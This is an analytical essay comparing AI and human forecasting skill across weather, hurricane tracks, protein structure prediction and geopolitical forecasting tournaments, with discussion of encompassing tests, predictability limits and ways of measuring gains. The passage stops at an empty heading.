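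*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the classical rule that the squared error of a plain average equals the average squared error of its members minus a term for how much they disagree. The second row of the table gives 1.22 − 0.31 = 0.91. A weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can therefore help a group more than a stronger one who repeats the group's existing forecasts, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out.

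Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so analysts estimate the weight from past forecasts:

outcome − model forecast = λ × (human forecast − model forecast) + remaining error

This is the encompassing test. If λ is zero, the model's forecast encompasses the human one, meaning the human forecast adds no useful information to the model's. In the example, λ is 0.32, so if the model forecasts 20 °C and the person forecasts 23 °C, the best combined forecast is about 21 °C.

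Many forecasters start from the model's number and edit it, in which case λ is the share of each edit worth keeping. At 1 the edits are the right size on average, and at 0 they are noise. At 0.32 they go in the right direction but are about three times too large. A forecaster who applied those edits in full would have an error variance of 1.44, higher than the model's, but applying a third of each edit would improve the model's forecast.

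The number of cases the test needs depends heavily on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, about 53 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting the human contribution. With a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the person's forecast falls to 0.08, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about 2,500.

### Weather forecasters and their guidance

The US National Weather Service has decades of data on people who work from a model's output. Since 1966 it has compared its local offices' forecasts with the guidance it gives them. Forecasters at a national centre produced that guidance at first. Between 1970 and 1972, the service replaced their guidance with statistical products that turn weather-model output into local temperatures and rain probabilities.

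*Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compared local forecasters with model-based guidance at 80 stations until 2004. The forecasters kept a consistent lead on daytime maximum temperature. On night-time minimum temperature, their lead was very small in the warm half of the year and shrank in the cold half. They usually led on the chance of rain too, but the guidance was more accurate at 48 hours in three of the last seasons. The guidance also improved faster. Its forecasts for tomorrow became as good as its forecasts for today had been 10 years earlier, while local forecasters took 20 years to make the same improvement.

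That comparison slightly favored the forecasters. They could look at two or more guidance products, but the service scored them against one official product, which wasn't necessarily the best.

Baars, Mass and Albright set a harder test in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* by averaging four guidance products. They used forecasts for 30 cities from July to early November 2003.

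| Forecast | Temperature error (°F) | Error on days of large change (°F) | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 2.35 | 3.64 | 0.094 |
| Average of four products | 2.29 | 3.48 | 0.090 |
| Best single product | 2.56 | 3.63 | 0.093 |

The forecasters beat each individual product on temperature but lost narrowly to the average of the products. They did no better on days when the temperature changed by at least 10 °F, when one might expect experience to help most. In Oklahoma City a decade earlier, forecasters had beaten an average of two products by 0.24 °F. The two studies cover different places and seasons, but they are consistent with better use of the models having removed the forecasters' lead.

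Neither result shows whether the forecasters had become redundant. Combining two forecasts of nearly equal accuracy reduces the error unless their errors are almost identical. With errors of 2.35 °F for the forecasters and 2.29 °F for the guidance, the human forecast would have added nothing only if the correlation between their errors was about 0.97 or higher. The correlation may have been high, since Baars and colleagues found that the biases of the two forecasts rose and fell together, which they attribute to forecasters' heavy use of the guidance. At a correlation of 0.9, the best combination would have lowered the error by only about 0.03 °F.

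The results are similar at the US Weather Prediction Center, whose forecasters predict rain and temperature for the whole country. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined their forecasts of at least an inch of rain in a day, using the threat score, another name for the critical success index. Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the two main US models for the first day. From 2008 to 2012 they scored 5–15% higher than ECMWF's model, and their lead over it nearly doubled during those years. At its usual rate of progress, the US global model would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters. An earlier estimate, for 2001, was 14 years, so the forecasters had been improving about as fast as the model.

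The results were different when Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters with the best automatic product available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected their typical errors. In 2012, the automatic product did as well as the forecasters for rain, even for falls of three inches. For maximum temperature five to seven days ahead, ECMWF's corrected ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters. They concluded that it was "premature to claim superiority by the human forecaster".

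When forecasters changed the statistical guidance for maximum temperature by more than 8 °F, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Smaller changes, which were more frequent, reduced it by about 5%. This is the best evidence in the study that forecasters recognise when guidance is badly wrong. But the guidance they edited was an ordinary product based on one model, and they could also see ECMWF's forecasts, so some of the large edits may have come from trusting a better model.

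The service's current product is the National Blend of Models, which corrects many models for their recent errors and combines them. Mass (2018), a co-author of the 2003 comparison, argued from the service's own temperature statistics that the blend was at least as good as the forecasters' product up to seven days ahead. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) had scored an earlier version and the forecasters at 1,319 weather stations and found them roughly equal. That version looked better than the forecasters only when scored against the gridded analysis its developers had used to tune it.

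By April 2026, the National Blend of Models had become the National Weather Service's forecast for days four to seven across the 48 contiguous states, according to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026). The Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits to it. For earlier days, local offices start from the blend and make their own changes, but the service plans a national process for those days too. Manikin and Rudack give no accuracy figures for the edits forecasters still make.

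A forecaster could anticipate some of the blend's errors. The blend corrects each model using its errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, so in the first heatwave of the year, a correction learned in late winter and spring can push an already hot forecast too high. During Hurricane Melissa, a 33-hour forecast from the old version had a top wind speed below 40 knots. Version 5.0 improved that forecast by using data from the National Hurricane Center. For visibility and snowfall, forecasters and researchers still choose each model's weight by judgement, because there is no reliable analysis to calculate the weights from.

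### People working with language models

In the best-known experiment on people and LLMs forecasting together, participants talked to a chatbot while they answered. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts from 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, each person forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same LLM instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used an older, weaker LLM told not to forecast.

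People using the good assistant made errors 24% lower than the control group's, and people using the bad one made errors 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants wasn't significant. Much of this odd result depended on one question about Bitcoin's computing power. Without it, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The bad assistant did forecast poorly on its own. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it directly about the migrants, its answer was nearly six times the true number.

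Part of the benefit may simply have been that participants got a figure of roughly the right size. They could type any number, and some typed wildly wrong ones. On some questions, the groups' average errors differed by up to a factor of 1,000 before Schoenegger and colleagues trimmed extreme values.

The experiment supports giving ordinary people a capable assistant. It provides much less evidence about whether those people improved on the assistant, because it compared groups of people with one another rather than with the LLM's own forecasts. It also had no group without an LLM. Schoenegger and colleagues had expected less skilled forecasters to benefit most and the crowd's median forecast to get worse as people converged on the chatbot's answers, but the data didn't consistently support either idea.

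*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined independent human and LLM predictions about new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than Gemini alone. No other pairing of a person with an LLM beat Gemini either, and the only pair that did slightly better was Gemini with another LLM, GPT-5 Mini.

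This is evidence against a human contribution, but weaker evidence than an encompassing test would provide. If the pool gave both sides equal weight, it could have failed for the reason shown in the first table. The study also tested only pooling after the fact, so it doesn't show whether people and LLMs would do better working together.

To be worth including in a combined forecast, a person also has to improve it more than another LLM would, and a person costs more. *AIA Forecaster* reports that averaging several independent runs of its system greatly improves accuracy, but that the gains shrink after a handful of runs. Adding a different LLM can then help, because its forecasts can differ in ways that more runs of the same system don't. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, the best team of five forecasts on Metaculus questions from 2025 drew on four different LLMs.

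### Complement or noise

Good Judgment uses AI throughout its client work but keeps people involved in all of it. As an example of what people contribute, it cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung towards the view that US interest rates would stop rising. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. In protein prediction, expert groups beat the default AlphaFold 3 at CASP16 by changing how they ran the AI. Telling the Future notes that leading forecasters already use AI for research, but that AI agents still fail to read some web pages and miss connections other forecasters would make.

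People will probably add less as models improve. A person stops adding anything once their errors correlate strongly enough with the model's, and that threshold falls as the model gets better. If the model's typical error in the earlier example halved while the person's stayed the same, the threshold would drop from 0.83 to 0.42. The correlation also tends to rise, because forecasters read the model's output and because both share the part of the error that nobody can predict. Novak and colleagues found it difficult to imagine forecasters improving accuracy in the long run. They also relay a warning from the meteorologist Lance Bosart that forecasters may lose the skill of spotting bad guidance as automation spreads.

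The evidence favours leaving the best blend mostly unchanged for everyday temperature and rain several days ahead. There is too little evidence to decide whether to do the same for unusual weather or forecasting questions. The encompassing test could settle much of this, but each field would need different data.

Much of the data exists for US weather. The Weather Prediction Center publishes errors for its own forecasts, the blend and the official forecasts side by side for days four to seven. Comparing average errors isn't enough, so analysts would need to match each edit with the blend's error on that day, estimate λ separately for large edits, and check the result on the following year's forecasts.

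Hurricane forecasts are harder to test because NHC's forecasters use GDMI as guidance. They could record one forecast before seeing the model's latest run and another afterwards. A λ above zero for the first forecast would show that they had independent information, and the second would show how well they used the model. The test would take several years because there are so few storms in a season.

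Manual groups and servers at CASP often use different software, but a laboratory could submit both its software's automatic choice and a version selected or altered by hand, with the same computing time for each.

Metaculus could pool the Pros' and the bots' forecasts on the questions both answered. The pool would almost certainly look good, because under the logarithmic score, an average of two probabilities never scores below the average of their separate scores. If one team says 80% and the other 70%, a forecast of 75% beats their average score by 0.2 points if the event happens and by 2 points if it doesn't. Two tied teams would therefore both score below their pool, whoever was on them. To learn whether people add something that more bots wouldn't, Metaculus would have to compare that pool with one made from the same bots and a second, equally accurate team of bots.

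## How much room for improvement is left in each field

Once an AI system predicts as well as the best people, errors in the ground truth and irreducible error still limit how far its measured error can fall. When errors in the ground truth set the limit, the system can keep improving while its score stays the same, and a better measurement will reveal the improvement. The system can't improve without new information if the remaining error is irreducible.

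Suppose a temperature forecast has a mean squared error of 4.0 against a thermometer's readings. If the thermometer's random error accounts for 0.5 of that and unpredictable weather for 1.5, a better model can remove at most 2.0.

### How closely two crystal structures agree

CASP's organisers think that predictions of most single proteins already match experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. One way to check this is to measure how much two experimental structures of the same protein differ. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 926 pairs of high-resolution crystal structures, where both structures in a pair had the same sequence but the molecules were packed differently. It also compared AlphaFold's predictions with published crystal structures.

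| Difference | Two crystal structures | AlphaFold and a crystal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 0.6 Å | 1.0 Å |
| Median after removing gradual distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains at least 1.5 Å apart | 6% | 20% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the data | 2% | 7% |

For the second row, they smoothly bent one structure towards the other to remove gradual drifts along the chain and shifts between domains. AlphaFold's backbone was then as close to the crystal structure as a second crystal structure was, so much of its extra backbone error was in the protein's overall shape. AlphaFold was still less accurate than experiment in the finer detail. Its side chains differed from the crystal structure, and clearly conflicted with the data, more than three times as often as those of a second crystal structure.

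By this test, AlphaFold had not reached the experimental limit. GDT_TS can barely show the remaining gap, because it gives full marks to any residue within 1 Å. Two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by 0.6 Å, so they would score close to 100 against each other.

The lowest achievable error is probably below 0.6 Å, because both structures contribute to the difference between them. If each differs from an average shape independently and by the same amount, a prediction of that average would be off from either one by about 0.6 ÷ √2, or 0.4 Å. On this rough estimate, a better predictor could remove around 0.6 Å of AlphaFold's 1.0 Å error.

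Part of the difference between two crystals of the same protein is also real, because neighbouring molecules push the protein into slightly different shapes. The sequence alone doesn't determine which crystal a laboratory will grow, so a predictor given only the sequence can't remove this part of the error, though one also given the crystal packing could remove some of it.

Terwilliger and colleagues found that where AlphaFold's predictions disagreed with published protein structures, the published structures were usually right. They were testing an argument by some researchers that AlphaFold may be more accurate than the structures it is scored against, because crystal data are unclear in places. The team compared the predictions and the published structures with 102 maps of electron density, which show where a crystal's atoms lie. They calculated the maps without using the published structures,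 starting from AlphaFold's own predictions, which if anything favoured AlphaFold. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, or 0.67 after removing distortion.

AlphaFold has more room for improvement where it is less confident. The median error was 0.6 Å for residues in its highest confidence band and 3.5 Å for those in the lowest. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins fall in the highest band. Many of the others are in stretches with no fixed shape, so even a better method could not find a single correct structure for them.

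### When a prediction fits the data better than the published structure

Checking predictions against the raw data gave a different result for NMR. Two of AlphaFold 2's three lowest scores at CASP14 were on NMR structures, and either the predictions or the structures could have been wrong.

In *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, Fowler and Williamson (2022) checked AlphaFold and NMR structures against chemical shifts, which are NMR signals that depend on each atom's surroundings. Their program uses the shifts to estimate how rigid each part of the protein chain is, calculates how rigid each part would be in a proposed structure, and scores the match from 0 to 200.

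For one of the two proteins, T1029, the best prediction from any group had a GDT_TS of only 45, mostly because of errors in the laboratory's structure. 51% of all the predictions fitted the chemical shifts better than the best of the laboratory's ten models. Researchers then found that the list of signals used to build the structure had left out many that were in the data. They made a new list and recalculated the structure, using AlphaFold 2's predictions as a guide. The new structure closely resembled AlphaFold 2's, which still fitted the chemical shifts slightly better.

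For the other protein, T1027, however, the laboratory's structure fitted the shifts better than any prediction did. AlphaFold 2 missed a short helix that seems to be present most of the time and added another that probably isn't. The protein is also so flexible that no single structure describes it well.

Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold's predictions for 904 human proteins with published NMR structures. An NMR structure is usually a set of models, and AlphaFold scored 28 points higher than the average model in the set but only 2 points higher than the best one. AlphaFold scored at least 50 points higher than the NMR structures for 30% of the proteins and at least 50 points lower for 2%. Its advantage came largely from placing hydrogen bonds correctly, which makes a structure more rigid.

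Laboratories had already published the structures, so this wasn't a blind test, and rigidity is only an indirect check on where the atoms are. But other kinds of NMR data support the same conclusion. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for small, fairly rigid proteins, AlphaFold's models fitted measured distances and bond orientations at least as well as the structures experts had built from those measurements.

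For such proteins, the published structure had limited how much improvement the scores could show, and scoring predictions against the raw data raised that limit. The same kind of check on crystals mostly confirmed that the predictions still had errors to correct.

### Why weather forecasts run out at about two weeks

In weather forecasting, the main limit comes from how errors grow. If errors doubled every two days regardless of size, each halving of the error in the starting conditions would extend a forecast by two days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach.

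In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors at small scales grow much faster than errors at large scales, and spread to larger scales. If so, each improvement in the starting conditions extends the forecast by less than the last. If the gains were two days, one day, half a day and so on, they would never add up to more than four days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. The claim goes further than ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow but better measurements can keep extending the forecast.

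Storms limit how far ahead the weather can be predicted because they make tiny differences in the atmosphere grow. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes simulations in which tiny differences scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. These differences then spread and grow until even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

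In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two global physics-based models to estimate how much forecasts could improve. They found that a nearly perfect model, with starting errors a tenth of those at the time, could extend forecasts by at most five days. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said then that forecasts were reliable for nine to ten days, which implies a limit of about two weeks. Gaining five more days would take 50 years at the traditional pace of one day per decade, or about 25 years at WeatherNext 3's recent pace.

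The estimate is not settled. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods and experiments, according to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). Other simulations give somewhat longer limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures depend on physics-based models behaving like the real atmosphere when errors are very small, which nobody can test directly.

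### Why learned models lack a butterfly effect

Learned models can respond differently from physics-based ones to very small changes in starting conditions. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather, a learned model, with ICON, a physics-based one. Selz and Craig ran each model several times from slightly different starting conditions and measured how quickly the forecasts drifted apart. When the starting differences matched today's uncertainty, the two models mostly agreed. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, ICON's forecasts separated very rapidly at first, but Pangu-Weather's drifted apart at almost the same slow rate as before. After three days, Pangu-Weather underestimated the spread, measured as wind energy, by a factor of about 100,000.

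Selz and Craig consider Pangu-Weather's behaviour a flaw in the model. If it were realistic, better starting conditions could extend forecasts without limit. Their 2026 study tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on the type of processor. Both studies used a single starting date, though the forecasts covered the whole globe.

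Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When the training data included everything, the networks' errors grew rapidly, much as in the real system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

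The same trade-off appeared between versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Forecasts from the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days. Errors in the one-hour version grew more like those of a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only two days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that learned models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small processes without reproducing the errors those processes amplify. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists thought. The simple system has a butterfly effect whatever data a network trains on, so the lack of one in a network is not evidence that the system lacks it.

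### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit most directly. Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions from which GraphCast would have made a much better forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran the model, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error.

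The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in an analysis, but they cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a subset of 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, predictions of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable up to 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist. But if small-scale errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for so long.

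The main objection is that the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's faults rather than errors in the analysis. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They replied that the average adjustment strengthened the tropical circulation, and other evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. They also got similar results with a different reanalysis.

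Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened the objection. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Fitting 1,536 numbers, equivalent to about 0.004% of the model's parameters, cut the error at ten days by 71%. Once the outcome is known, very different changes can improve a forecast by similar amounts, so the improvement doesn't show what was wrong with the original forecast.

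They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both models. This reduced the typical error in the large-scale pressure pattern by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. These smaller figures are better evidence of what more accurate starting conditions could achieve, although the two models may share some errors and the method still relies on hindsight. Vonich and Hakim now say the new results make their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts less certain.

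The best-supported estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted is still about two weeks, but it comes from models. How much today's forecasts can improve depends less on the exact limit because, according to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only after starting errors fall to about 10–20% of their current size.

### Storm tracks and recorded positions

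Christopher Landsea and John Cangialosi of the National Hurricane Center suggested in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (2018) that forecasts of a storm's track might be approaching the limit of predictability.

GDMI's lower track errors in 2025 show that the official forecasts still had room to improve. Progress can slow because current methods are reaching their limits, even if storms could still be predicted more accurately. Similarly, the best CASP scores for easy proteins had levelled off before AlphaFold 2 raised them.

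For short forecasts, the recorded position of the storm also matters. The National Hurricane Center's best track is itself a reconstruction, and a weak storm may not have a clear centre to find. Suppose the recorded positions are typically wrong by 10 nautical miles, independently of the forecast. This figure is only an illustration. If we treat GDMI's average Atlantic errors as root-mean-square errors, we can calculate how much of the squared error would come from the record:

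| Lead time | GDMI's track error (nautical miles) | Share of squared error from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 19.6 | 26% |
| 24 hours | 26.4 | 14% |
| 48 hours | 41.4 | 6% |
| 72 hours | 66.5 | 2% |
| 120 hours | 173.1 | 0.3% |

Under this assumption, errors in the recorded storm position would make even a perfect 12-hour forecast appear to miss by 10 nautical miles. That might partly explain why the official forecast, GDMI and the consensus aid HCCA were all within one nautical mile of each other at 12 hours in the Atlantic. All three also start from the same uncertain estimate of the storm's current position. By three days, errors in the record hardly affect the score, so any limit at that range must come from the atmosphere, the models or the observations the models start from.

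### The lowest reachable Brier score

Forecasting questions usually have a clear answer, so their ground truth contains little error. Organisers sometimes resolve a question wrongly, but if they did so on 1% of questions, this would add at most 0.01 to a forecaster's average Brier score. The effect would largely cancel out in a comparison of two forecasters who answered the same questions.

Irreducible error is a much bigger problem. Even a forecaster who states an event's true probability p, given everything anyone could know when the forecast is due, expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a question at 50%, 0.09 for one at 90% and about 0.01 for one at 99%. Over many questions, the lowest expected score is the mean of these values. If half the questions in a tournament were at 2%, three in ten at 10% and the rest at 30%, the best possible forecaster would expect to score 0.079.

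We can't calculate this limit for a real tournament, because we see only whether each event happened, not how probable it was. Suppose 90 of 100 questions resolve yes. Every event might have had a 90% chance, or 90 might have been certain to happen and 10 certain not to, for reasons that someone could have discovered.

| | Every event had a 90% chance | 90 were certain, 10 impossible |
|---|---|---|
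| Events that happened | 90 | 90 |
| Score for saying 90% every time | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best possible score | 0.09 | 0 |

A forecaster who says 90% every time gets the same score and is perfectly calibrated in both versions. Nobody can do better in the first version, while all the error in the second can be removed. The two versions can be told apart only when somebody finds a way to distinguish the 10 events from the 90.

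If a forecaster gets a low score and luck doesn't explain it, the limit is at least that low. But forecasters who stop improving haven't necessarily reached the limit, because they may all be missing the same information.

The lowest error a forecaster can achieve also depends on the questions. It usually falls as an event approaches and more information becomes available, so it may be much lower for one-week questions than for one-year questions on the same subjects. For temperatures and other quantities with long records, analysts can estimate the probabilities from many similar cases, but they have far fewer comparable cases for wars and leadership changes.

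### Are trained forecasters already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that such forecasts have a lot of irreducible error and that trained forecasters are already close to the limit.

So far, the 2026 results fit this prediction. AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench and the Pro Forecasters on Metaculus, but haven't established a clear overall lead over either. But we would also see these results if AI systems were still improving quickly and had only just caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that ForecastBench isn't saturated and that AI systems may exceed the superforecasters' accuracy.

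Neither test matches the prediction exactly. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics, and Metaculus includes questions about company results as well as politics. An AI lead on those questions wouldn't refute a claim about geopolitics. To test that claim, researchers would need to select the geopolitical questions beforehand and compare scores on those alone, which would leave a much smaller sample.

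Some evidence also suggests that the human forecasters in these tests could have been more accurate. Metaculus thinks its Pros probably improved between 2024 and 2025, partly by learning to work as a team. ForecastBench's superforecasters worked in smaller groups than Good Judgment normally uses and couldn't update their forecasts. If more people and better teamwork improve the forecasts, some of the original error was avoidable. But the improvements could be small, and improving a human team isn't evidence that AI will beat it.

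A stronger test would combine human and AI forecasts. If superforecasters were already as accurate as the available information allows, adding an independent AI forecast could not improve their expected score, so a reliable improvement on new questions would show that they had missed something. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the AI might have missed the same thing.

Parity between AI systems and the Pros after one year of rapid improvement is weak evidence that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The evidence will be much stronger if newer systems keep getting better at research and reasoning but still only match the Pros for several years. If they instead gain a lasting lead of five or ten points per question on geopolitical questions, it will be hard to maintain that people were near the limit.

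### How the limit changes the meaning of a gain

In October 2025, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.081. Suppose an AI system scored 0.075 on the same scale. The gain of 0.006 could be a large or small part of what was possible:

Share of removable error removed = (human score − AI score) ÷ (human score − lowest reachable score)

| Lowest reachable score | Human error that could be removed | Share the AI removes | Error still removable |
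|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 7% | 0.075 |
| 0.03 | 0.051 | 12% | 0.045 |
| 0.06 | 0.021 | 29% | 0.015 |
| 0.07 | 0.011 | 55% | 0.005 |

The AI's forecasts are equally accurate in every row. If the lowest achievable error is 0.06, the AI has removed 29% of the avoidable error in the human forecasts, and later systems could improve by up to another 0.015. If it is 0.03, the AI has removed only 12%, and later systems could improve by three times as much.

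Based on the scores alone, the AI could have removed anywhere from 7% to all of the removable error. It has removed 7% if the limit is zero, the lowest possible value, and all of it if the limit is 0.075, the AI's own score. The limit can't be higher than 0.075 unless the AI's score was lucky.

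## How to express a distance above the human mark

Error scores rank forecasters, but the distances between the scores are harder to interpret. Suppose three systems have Brier scores of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The second system improves on the first by 0.05, and the third improves on the second by only 0.03. On the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues calculate from the same scores, the systems get 70%, 80% and 90%, so the two improvements are equal. Both scales give the same order, and neither is the one correct measure of distance.

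Researchers often translate a gap into more familiar terms. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues also described this gap as 25% more error and as less than one major generation of models, because GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by 0.030. The gap sounds larger as a percentage than as a fraction of a model generation.

### Hours of lead time

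A gain in lead time is how much further ahead a new model can forecast with the same error as an old one. Google DeepMind uses this measure for its cyclone model, whose three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts. To calculate the gain, analysts plot error against lead time for both models, choose a level of error, and measure the horizontal distance between the curves at that level.

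Lead time has a clear practical meaning. If a port closes only when the expected track error is below 60 nautical miles, forecasts that reach that accuracy earlier let it decide earlier.

However, the number of hours gained depends on how fast errors grow with lead time and on how much the forecast has improved. In the Atlantic in 2025, GDMI's track error at three days was 18% lower than the official forecast's, a gain of about nine hours. In the eastern Pacific, its error at five days was 22% lower, only a slightly larger improvement, but the gain was about 17 hours.

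The problem is worse for intensity. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity error was 10.3 knots at two days and 10.5 at three. A model that beat the three-day forecast by 0.2 knots would have gained a day of lead time. Between four and five days the official error fell slightly, from 14.5 to 14.2 knots, so the same error can correspond to more than one lead time.

### Years of past progress

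Meteorologists often convert gains in lead time into years of progress by assuming that forecasts improve by one day per decade. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) gives this rate for forecasts three to ten days ahead. It measures accuracy by the anomaly correlation of the large-scale pressure pattern about 5 km up, and counts forecasts scoring above 60% as useful. Google's *Ask a Scientist* applies the same rate to cyclones and describes the company's gain as a decade of progress in one generation of models.

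Another trend gives fewer years for the same gain. Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that the European Centre's ensemble forecasts for nine to ten days ahead had become as good as its forecasts for four to five days ahead were in the late 1990s. That is a gain of five days in roughly 25 years, or two days per decade. The two rates don't contradict each other, because Richardson's comes from a skill score based on the CRPS for temperatures about 1.5 km up. But a one-day gain equals ten years of progress at the first rate and five at Richardson's, so the six hours that WeatherNext 3 gained over its predecessor equal either two and a half years or 15 months.

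The number of years can also change with the unit used to measure the gain. Google DeepMind compared its cyclone model's gain with a decade of progress in the European Centre's ensemble. In that time, the ensemble gained about 22 hours of lead time and reduced its track error by 65 km. The AI model improved on the ensemble by 27 hours, or 100 km. At the ensemble's rate of progress, a 27-hour gain would take about 12 years and a 100 km gain about 15.

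For intensity, the developers used the record of HWRF, a specialised US hurricane model that had gained about 31 hours in a decade. Their model was 40 hours ahead of HWRF, or about 13 years of progress at that rate. But official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic hardly improved between 1970 and 2010. At the pace of those decades, the same gain would take more than 40 years.

Protein prediction has the same problem, because other groups were also making progress. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the second-best method at CASP14 outperformed the best one from the previous round. On the hardest targets, the best models from groups other than DeepMind scored 4.5 GDT_TS points higher than the best models of 2018, two years earlier. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's 18-point lead was worth eight years of progress, if we ignore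 the differences between the two sets of proteins.

Other groups didn't need eight years to catch up, though, because they could build on AlphaFold 2. And at the nearly flat rate of improvement that Kryshtafovych and colleagues found between 2022 and 2024, even a one-point gain could equal decades of progress.

On ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues found that the best LLMs' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when the models were given the market price, and by 0.036 a year when they weren't. A gain of 0.020 points therefore equals about 16 months of progress with the market price, or about seven months without it.

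### The human range

We can also compare an AI system's lead over the best people with the distance between the best people and ordinary people:

Lead in human ranges = (best people's error − AI's error) ÷ (ordinary people's error − best people's error)

A result of 1 would mean that the AI is as far ahead of the best people as they are of ordinary people. The two human scores come from Karger and colleagues, who scored a panel of the public and a panel of superforecasters on the same questions in 2024. The last column of the table converts a hypothetical AI lead of 0.006 Brier points to this measure.

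| Questions | Public | Superforecasters | Human range | Lead of 0.006, in human ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| Market | 0.089 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Overall | 0.121 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 0.24 |

Measured in human ranges, the same lead is more than twice as large on market questions as on dataset questions, because the two human panels' scores were closer together on market questions. On questions that nobody can predict well, the best people and ordinary people would get nearly the same score, so a tiny AI lead could amount to several human ranges.

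In Dominus's figures for August 2026, Cassi's system is 0.0047 Brier points ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, or about 0.3 of the human range. This figure is rough, partly because Karger and colleagues scored some of the 2024 market questions before they had resolved. Chance is a bigger problem, because the 95% interval for the superforecasters' market score is more than two human ranges wide, so we can't tell from these data whether Cassi's system is ahead.

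The ratio also depends on who counts as ordinary. The public's score is for its median forecast, and a typical individual would probably do worse. If individuals averaged 0.171, for example, the overall human range would be three times as wide, and the 0.006 lead would shrink from 0.24 of the range to 0.08. Counting experienced Metaculus users as ordinary would probably narrow the range and make the lead look larger.

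### Value to a decision

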